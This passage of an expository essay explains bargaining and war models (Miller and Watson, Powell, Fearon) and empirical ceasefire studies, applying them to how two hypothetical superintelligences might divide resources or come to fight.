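The same expectations can make the two sides fight before they settle. Fernandez and Glazer found equilibria in which the union strikes for several periods before reaching an agreement. In the example, both sides might expect to settle on a wage of 60 after a strike that uses up a fifth of the value of their relationship, leaving the union with 48 and the firm with 32. Neither will try to settle sooner if both expect that whoever tries will get their own worst outcome, which is 40 for the union and 30 for the firm. Fernandez and Glazer thought that tariff wars and actual wars might happen for similar reasons.

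Later research examined how bad such disputes can be and when a strike is the best tactic. In *On Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, Houba and Wen found the exact limits on what each side can get. They also showed that when one side is more patient than the other, both may prefer a delayed agreement to many of the agreements they could reach immediately. In *Strikes and Holdouts*, Cramton and Tracy modelled how a union chooses its threat and used the model to interpret data on contract negotiations. The appeal of a strike in their model depends on economic conditions.

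A blockade could give A the same kind of leverage over B. Suppose a treaty gives each of them 50 units of income, and A can block B's trade while they talk, which reduces A's income to 30 and B's to 10. If A never blocks trade, the treaty stands. If A blocks it whenever they disagree, they settle on 60 for A and 40 for B. If A blocks it only after B refuses A's offers, A gets about 70.

So A could overturn an equal treaty without a binding threat and without a high enough chance of victory to make war worthwhile. This result supports the drift claim more than any other so far. But the model doesn't imply that drift will happen. A and B could just as well expect A never to use the blockade, and A's strength doesn't determine which they expect. A plan that included the blockade would also fail Farrell and Maskin's tests for renegotiation, since both agents would rather go back to 50-50.

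### Planning for disagreement

The economists David Miller and Joel Watson thought those tests went too far. If a plan passes them, the players never have anything to gain from negotiating, so it makes no difference who bargains better. Yet people who fail to agree often waste money, for instance on strikes and lockouts. *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) allows for such waste but limits what the players can expect after a refusal.

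In each round, chance selects one player to make a proposal about how they should play from then on. The other accepts or refuses, they can pay each other, and then they choose their actions. No court enforces what they agree. Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, explain the three axioms that give the talks meaning:

- If the players agree to switch to something that their present plan already prescribes after a different history, they do it.
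- If a player refuses a proposal, what happens next doesn't depend on who made it, what it was or whether anyone has paid the other in that round.
- If the players agree to switch to one of the best plans that satisfy the first two axioms, they do it.

The axiom about refusals prevents players from rewarding each other for rejecting good proposals, as they can in Safronov and Strulovici's model, where the talks rule out nothing. Each round of talks therefore has a definite disagreement point. The proposer offers the other player just enough to accept and keeps the rest of the gain. Before the proposer is randomly selected, each player thus expects its disagreement payoff plus a fixed fraction of the gain from agreeing. This fraction, called the player's bargaining weight, equals its chance of being selected.

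The players reach a weighted Nash bargaining solution, but the disagreement point, which is what happens if talks fail, can depend on how they have behaved. When they make an agreement, they also settle what they will do if the next talks fail, and they can make this worse for whoever breaks the agreement. A player who cheats then enters the next talks in a weaker position. In this theory, players always agree, so the bad outcomes they plan for never happen but still affect the terms.

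An earlier draft, Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, applies the theory to a prisoner's dilemma in which the players can pay each other. Suppose the game has Farrell and Maskin's payoffs, the players have equal weights, and player 2 has cheated. If the next talks fail, player 2 is supposed to cooperate while player 1 defects, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of −1. Player 2 could instead defect and get 0 that round, so the plan has to give player 2 enough later to make up for the −1.

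If talks fail, the players produce a total of 2 in the round, instead of the 4 they would produce by cooperating. Agreement therefore saves 2 units, and player 2 gets half of them. If this happens in every round, player 2 averages 1 and player 1 averages 3. Neither player can average less than 1, and patient players can sustain any division between 1:3 and 3:1. If player 1 has a bargaining weight of 60%, meaning it gets 60% of the units saved by agreement, it gets between 30% and 80% of the total.

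The theory predicts the total much more precisely than the folk theorem does, because every contractual equilibrium, as Miller and Watson call their solution, produces the same total. It is less precise about its division. In this example, it narrows the range of efficient divisions from everything between 0:4 and 4:0 to the middle half. Where the players start within that range depends on what would happen if their first talks failed. They would have no previous agreement to fall back on, so Miller and Watson leave this to something outside the relationship, such as a social norm, which two superintelligences from different galaxies may not have.

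### Do bargaining weights measure power?

In Miller and Watson's model, an agent's weight is only its chance of making the next proposal. They take the weights as given, and nothing in the model connects them to military strength. If A's weight were 60% because it would win a war with that probability, A would get 60% of whatever agreement saved, as someone who expects proportional terms might hope.

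In Rubinstein's game, where the players take turns making offers, their bargaining weights depend on how patient they are. If the main reason to settle is the risk of accidental war, the weights are nearly equal however strong the parties are, and strength affects the terms only through what each would get from the war. An AI might gain some control over who makes offers, perhaps by running the negotiation channel, but a weak agent could do this as well as a strong one.

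A larger weight isn't always an advantage either. In one of the examples in Miller and Watson's 2023 article, a worker chooses an effort e. This costs the worker e² and is worth e + e² to the employer, so the total gain is e. No court can enforce payment for the effort. The worker makes it because good work leads to a better deal in the next talks, and that reward depends on the worker's weight. The highest effort they can sustain is

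worker's weight × δ/(1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9 and the weights are equal, the effort is 4.5, and the worker and the employer each get 2.25 per period after good work. If the employer's weight rises to 90%, the effort falls to 0.9 because the employer can no longer promise the worker a worthwhile reward. The employer then gets only 0.81, despite its larger share. Two AIs that relied on each other's voluntary effort could have the same problem, and the one with the larger weight might prefer to give up some of that weight.

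The consequences of a refusal must also depend on how the worker has behaved. After good work, the worker responds to a refusal by making no effort for one period, which gives the employer a reason to offer a bonus. After bad work, a refusal requires the worker to work hard for no immediate pay. If every refusal sent both sides to their outside options for the period, good and bad work would lead to the same deal, so the worker would make no effort.

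Economists who study labour markets often choose weights that fit their data or estimate them from past negotiations. Superintelligences have no such record, so assuming that A's weight is 60% would be little more than a guess. Miller and Watson also keep the weights fixed throughout the relationship. In their theory, doubling A's army would not change its chance of making the next offer. The larger army would help A only by changing what A could do to B, or get for itself, after B refused.

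## Whether a shift in power undoes an agreement

If A's army doubles after A and B sign an agreement, A can expect more from a breakdown than it could when they negotiated. Buchanan thought the terms would then tend to shift with power, whereas a complete merger would keep the old terms however much the balance of power had changed. The repeated-game results mostly don't address the question, because they assume the players face the same choices every round.

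Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* studies parties that can foresee a shift in power. If nothing binds them, they may never reach an agreement that could be renegotiated, because the party about to lose power does better by fighting while it is still strong.

### A war that both sides can foresee

Suppose that A and B have 100 units to divide in each of three periods and care equally about all three. A would win a war in the first period with probability 0.8. From the second period on, its chance will be only 0.3, and both know this. A war destroys 20% of everything not yet divided and gives the rest to the winner.

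If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 300 = 192 units. B would give up units to avoid war, but it can hand over at most the first period's 100 units at once. In the second period, 200 units will remain, and B could expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 200 = 112 of them by going to war. B won't accept less than that, so A can count on at most 88. Peace is therefore worth at most 188 units to A, so A attacks.

| | A | B |
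|---|---|---|
| War now | 192 | 48 |
| Best peace for A without binding promises | 188 | 112 |
| Binding deal | 192 to 252 | 108 to 48 |

B would promise A more than 188 units, since war leaves B with only 48. But A has no reason to believe a promise that B will later gain by breaking. If B could bind itself, any deal that gave A between 192 and 252 units would suit both. The Nash solution, measured from the war payoffs, gives A 222 units and B 78, which is a 74-26 split in every period. Those terms would still hold in the third period, when A would win a war only 30% of the time.

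Weak enforcement therefore lets a party use threats to revise an agreement. In the argument from renegotiation, B's later demand changes the terms, but here A's fear of that demand prevents the deal.

A little enforcement would be enough in this case. If B put up a bond of slightly more than four units, which it would lose by attacking, A could expect more than 192 from peace. A policy of refusing to give in to threats wouldn't help A, because B would not be bluffing.

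### How large and how sudden the shift must be

Powell derived a general condition. Let M be what the rising party could secure by force today, and M′ what it could secure in the next period. Let N be what the other party could secure today, and T the value of everything still to be divided. Peace breaks down if

δM′ − M > T − (M + N)

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side measures what the two parties would save by not fighting. In the example, B is the rising party and δ is 1. The shift is 112 − 48 = 64, and the saving is 300 − (48 + 192) = 60.

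Small changes to the example would prevent the war. B could offer enough if A's chance fell to 33% instead of 30%, or if war destroyed 22% of the resources instead of 20%. B could also keep the peace if the same decline took longer. If A's chance fell to 55% in the second period and 30% in the third, B could expect only 72 units from a war in the second period, so it could credibly offer A up to 228.

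The condition is simpler when the parties are very patient and have no last period. If war destroys a fraction d of everything, and the rising party's chance of victory is about to increase permanently by Δ, there will be a war if

Δ × (1 − d) > d

With d at 20%, a shift of just over 25 percentage points is enough to undo an agreement. The three-period example requires 47.5 points, because B can hand over a third of everything while it is still weak. In a very long future, one period is worth almost nothing. Patience therefore makes agreement harder here, although it helps players sustain agreements in repeated games. If two superintelligences expected to last for billions of years, a few years of income could hardly compensate one of them for a lasting loss of power.

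An advantage to striking first creates the same problem even if neither side is growing stronger. Suppose A would win with probability 75% if it attacked first and 45% if B did. If war destroys 20% of the resources, attacking first is worth 60 of every 100 units to A and 44 to B. No division can give both of them that much. Powell explained this as another shift in power, since a party that makes an offer instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. Two equally strong agents that could disable each other in a surprise attack might be in this position from the start.

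### Concessions that make the other side stronger

Factories and territory are often sources of power, so if B gives them to A instead of income, each transfer changes what the parties can demand next. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this with two states that repeatedly divide territory. In each round, one state announces a new division, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. The odds of victory depend on how much territory each side held in the previous round, as if the announcing state had just seized land and had not yet had time to use it.

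Fearon proved that if small transfers change the odds of winning a war only slightly, the other state won't fight over the first small loss, even though giving way makes it weaker and invites another demand. The state making the demands takes just enough in each round to leave its rival indifferent between fighting and giving way. It prefers this to war because it keeps everything that war would have wasted. The result is a series of small concessions, which Fearon called "salami tactics", after the economist Thomas Schelling. The more the states care about the future, the less territory changes hands in each round.

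Fearon's model supports the drift claim better than Powell's 1996 models do. In Powell's models, an existing division lasts if neither side would rather fight than keep it, but in Fearon's, a state can take land it wouldn't have fought for and leave its rival to decide whether the loss is worth a war.

Where the drift ends depends on how strongly holdings affect the odds of victory. Suppose A holds 60 units and makes all the demands, and the cost of war is small. The table compares two rules for these odds.

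| Each side's odds are proportional to | A's chance of winning at 60-40 | Final division |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of its holdings | 55% | About 50-50 |
| The square of its holdings | 69% | A has everything |

Under the square-root rule, A's share is larger than its chance of winning, so the division moves back towards equality. International relations scholars call this defence dominance. Fearon found that almost any starting point then leads to the same stable division. Under the square rule, a case of offence dominance, A's lead helps it gain even more. If a unit in the next round is worth 0.9 units now, A gains only about half a unit in the first round, but it holds 90 units after a little over 20 rounds. An equal split would last only until a slight disturbance.

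Fearon showed that the same patterns appear under almost any bargaining procedure in which either side can fight instead of accepting a deal, as long as the divisions keep moving in one direction.

When the states are very patient and neutral about risk, a division in this model is stable if each side's share equals its chance of winning, as someone who expects proportional terms would predict. Under defence dominance, only one division meets this condition. The result depends on Fearon's assumption that each state bears a fixed cost of war once, which, as Powell pointed out, becomes negligible next to an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys 20% of all future resources, the result depends on who makes the demands. Under the square-root rule, A ends up with about 67 units if it makes all the demands and about 33 if B does.

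The claim that terms are proportional to power can also be empty when power comes from holdings. If A's chance of winning always equalled its share of the resources, then 50-50, 60-40 and 90-10 divisions would all match the balance of power, and the claim would rule out none of them.

Peace is less secure when one small transfer greatly changes the odds of winning a war. Fearon's example is land on the far side of a mountain range or river, which gives whoever holds it a sudden military advantage. A state might be willing to lose the land but fight because of what its rival could demand afterwards. Factories that let one AI build weapons the other couldn't match might have the same effect. Peace is also less secure when the agents can transfer assets only in large blocks, since a patient agent may prefer war to even the smallest possible concession.

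The size of the jump in power needed to cause a war depends on which state has the stronger bargaining position. Powell showed that if the dissatisfied state makes all the offers, a jump of any size can be enough, because its rival would lose power and get none of the savings from peace in return. If the satisfied state makes the offers, it receives those savings, and only a large jump outweighs them. If war would destroy 20% of the resources, the jump must be at least 25 points.

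### Other promises that need enforcement

Some theorists had argued that states fight over sacred places and other indivisible prizes because no compromise exists. Powell replied that both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds as the war. But the loser may not accept the result. If A draws lots with B at 60-40 odds and loses, it gets nothing, while a war would still be worth 48 units to it. Lotteries that agents might use in place of war therefore need as much enforcement as any other deal.

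Peace can also fail because weapons are expensive. Suppose A and B split 100 units equally, but each has to spend 11 a year to deter the other. That leaves them 78 units between them. A war would leave 80, and the winner could then stop arming. A keeps 39 units a year in peace and can expect 48 from war, so it attacks even though neither side's power has changed. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. A binding agreement to disarm would remove the problem, but each side would have to trust the other to keep it.

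Powell also dropped the assumption that each party acts as one agent. Suppose A is a country, and the faction in power keeps 80% of whatever the country gets. The faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if it makes peace and a 90% chance if it fights and the country wins. A as a whole would accept any settlement worth at least 48 units, but its rulers would want about 71. B will concede no more than 68, so they fight. The opposition could prevent the war by promising to share the country's income generously if it took over, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Two governments that controlled superintelligences might fight for this reason even if the AIs could find terms that suited both countries.

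### What wars between states show

Powell's 1996 models offer a rival explanation of war, which is uncertainty about what the other side would accept. In 2006, Powell argued that uncertainty doesn't explain long wars well, because fighting teaches each side about the other. He cited a study by Fearon in which 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. Fearon observed that after a few years the two sides usually understand each other's strength and determination, yet they keep fighting. We would expect this if neither side could trust the other to keep a settlement, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

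Powell gave a similar reading of the Second World War. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while they were unsure what he wanted. Britain became readier to fight as it became more certain that it was unwilling to satisfy him. On this reading, uncertainty was not the whole problem, because if it had been, learning Hitler's aims would have let Britain and France offer enough to keep the peace.

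Hitler was uncertain about Britain too. On 25 August 1939 he ordered the attack on Poland and cancelled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. But in the summer of 1940 he attacked Britain because it was standing firm. Powell concluded that uncertainty affected when the war began more than whether it happened, though he acknowledged that this is a judgment about what would have happened without it.

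Statistical studies compare how long peace lasted after many wars. In *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), Suzanne Werner argued that former enemies often return to war because one of them wants to renegotiate the terms, for instance after a change in relative power. Werner and Yuen developed this argument in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005). They accepted that monitoring and penalties can help, but thought these would often be inadequate if one side believed another war would bring better terms.

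Two of their findings support this view. Ceasefires made under outside pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars whose battles had consistently gone the same way, so that both sides could see who would probably win if they fought again. This is evidence that peace is fragile when someone expects to gain from war, as the minimum claim implies. It does not test the single-division claim, because a ceasefire could satisfy both sides without dividing anything in proportion to their strength.

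Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, used hazard analysis to examine whether the agreement itself affects how long peace lasts, using international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. Hazard analysis estimates the risk that peace will break down at each moment, given that it has lasted until then. Peace tended to last longer when agreements were stronger. Demilitarized zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from third parties and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long it lasted.

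The main difficulty is selection, because countries that already want peace may find it easier to sign a strong agreement. The agreement would then be a result of peace rather than a cause. *Scraps of Paper?* addresses this by controlling for other influences on peace, such as how decisive the victory was, how much the war cost and the two sides' relative capabilities. Researchers in this field usually measure capabilities with an index that combines population, industrial output and military strength. This index is only a rough guide to who would win a particular war, and it can leave out what the negotiators knew about each other.

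A later study, *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008), reached a different conclusion about agreements. It expanded Fortna's data to cover all ceasefires in wars between states from 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Peace lasted longer when the war ended with one side replacing the other's government. This effect faded over time if the new government was a puppet but persisted if it was a democracy.

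The result for imposed governments has its own selection problem, since a country that can replace its enemy's government has usually won decisively. Lo and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the new government from that of the decisive victory by also testing other possible influences, including changes in the balance of power after the war.

Outside pressure raises the same difficulty. Diplomats may step in mainly where peace is already unlikely, so the ceasefires they arrange would fail more often even if the pressure did no harm. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, recorded every case of outside pressure in a sample of ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and compared ceasefires that were as similar as possible except for the pressure. Ceasefires with diplomatic pressure were still more likely to break down, while economic pressure made no difference in the long run.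 Ceasefires with military pressure lasted longer. Matching can account only for measured differences, but these results make sense if diplomacy can stop a war without changing what either side expects from starting another.

### Agents that can predict and bind

Superintelligences might avoid some of the failures in this record. States often have to fight to find out who is stronger, but two AIs that could accurately predict the outcome of a war would know this before they negotiated. Their first agreement might then be as durable as the ceasefires that Werner and Yuen found after one-sided wars. But prediction alone does not solve the three-period problem, because A attacks in that example precisely because it predicts that it will soon be weak.

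The record is weaker evidence about agents that can bind themselves, because none of the measures in Fortna's study makes a new war impossible. A demilitarized zone gives warning of an attack, and peacekeepers give a government more to lose by attacking, but a determined government can still attack. Fortna therefore disagrees with Lo and colleagues about how much partial enforcement can help. Even if treaties between states were worthless, two AIs might still be able to trust a successor whose design they had both checked.

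Imposed governments are a closer parallel to a merger, because they change what one side wants as well as what it can do. The effect of puppet governments fades, which suggests that the change may not last if the old interests survive. A hidden faction would pose the same danger to a merged AI. But the winner imposes these governments after a war, whereas the parties to a value handshake would have to agree to it beforehand.

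They would also have to agree in time. Suppose A and B could build a perfectly reliable enforcement system, but it wouldn't be ready until the second period. A could take all 100 units in the first period and then sign a binding deal for the remaining 200. By then A's chance of winning a war would be 30%, and the Nash solution would give it 68 of those units. A's total of 168 would be less than the 192 it could expect from attacking at once, so A would attack before the system was finished.
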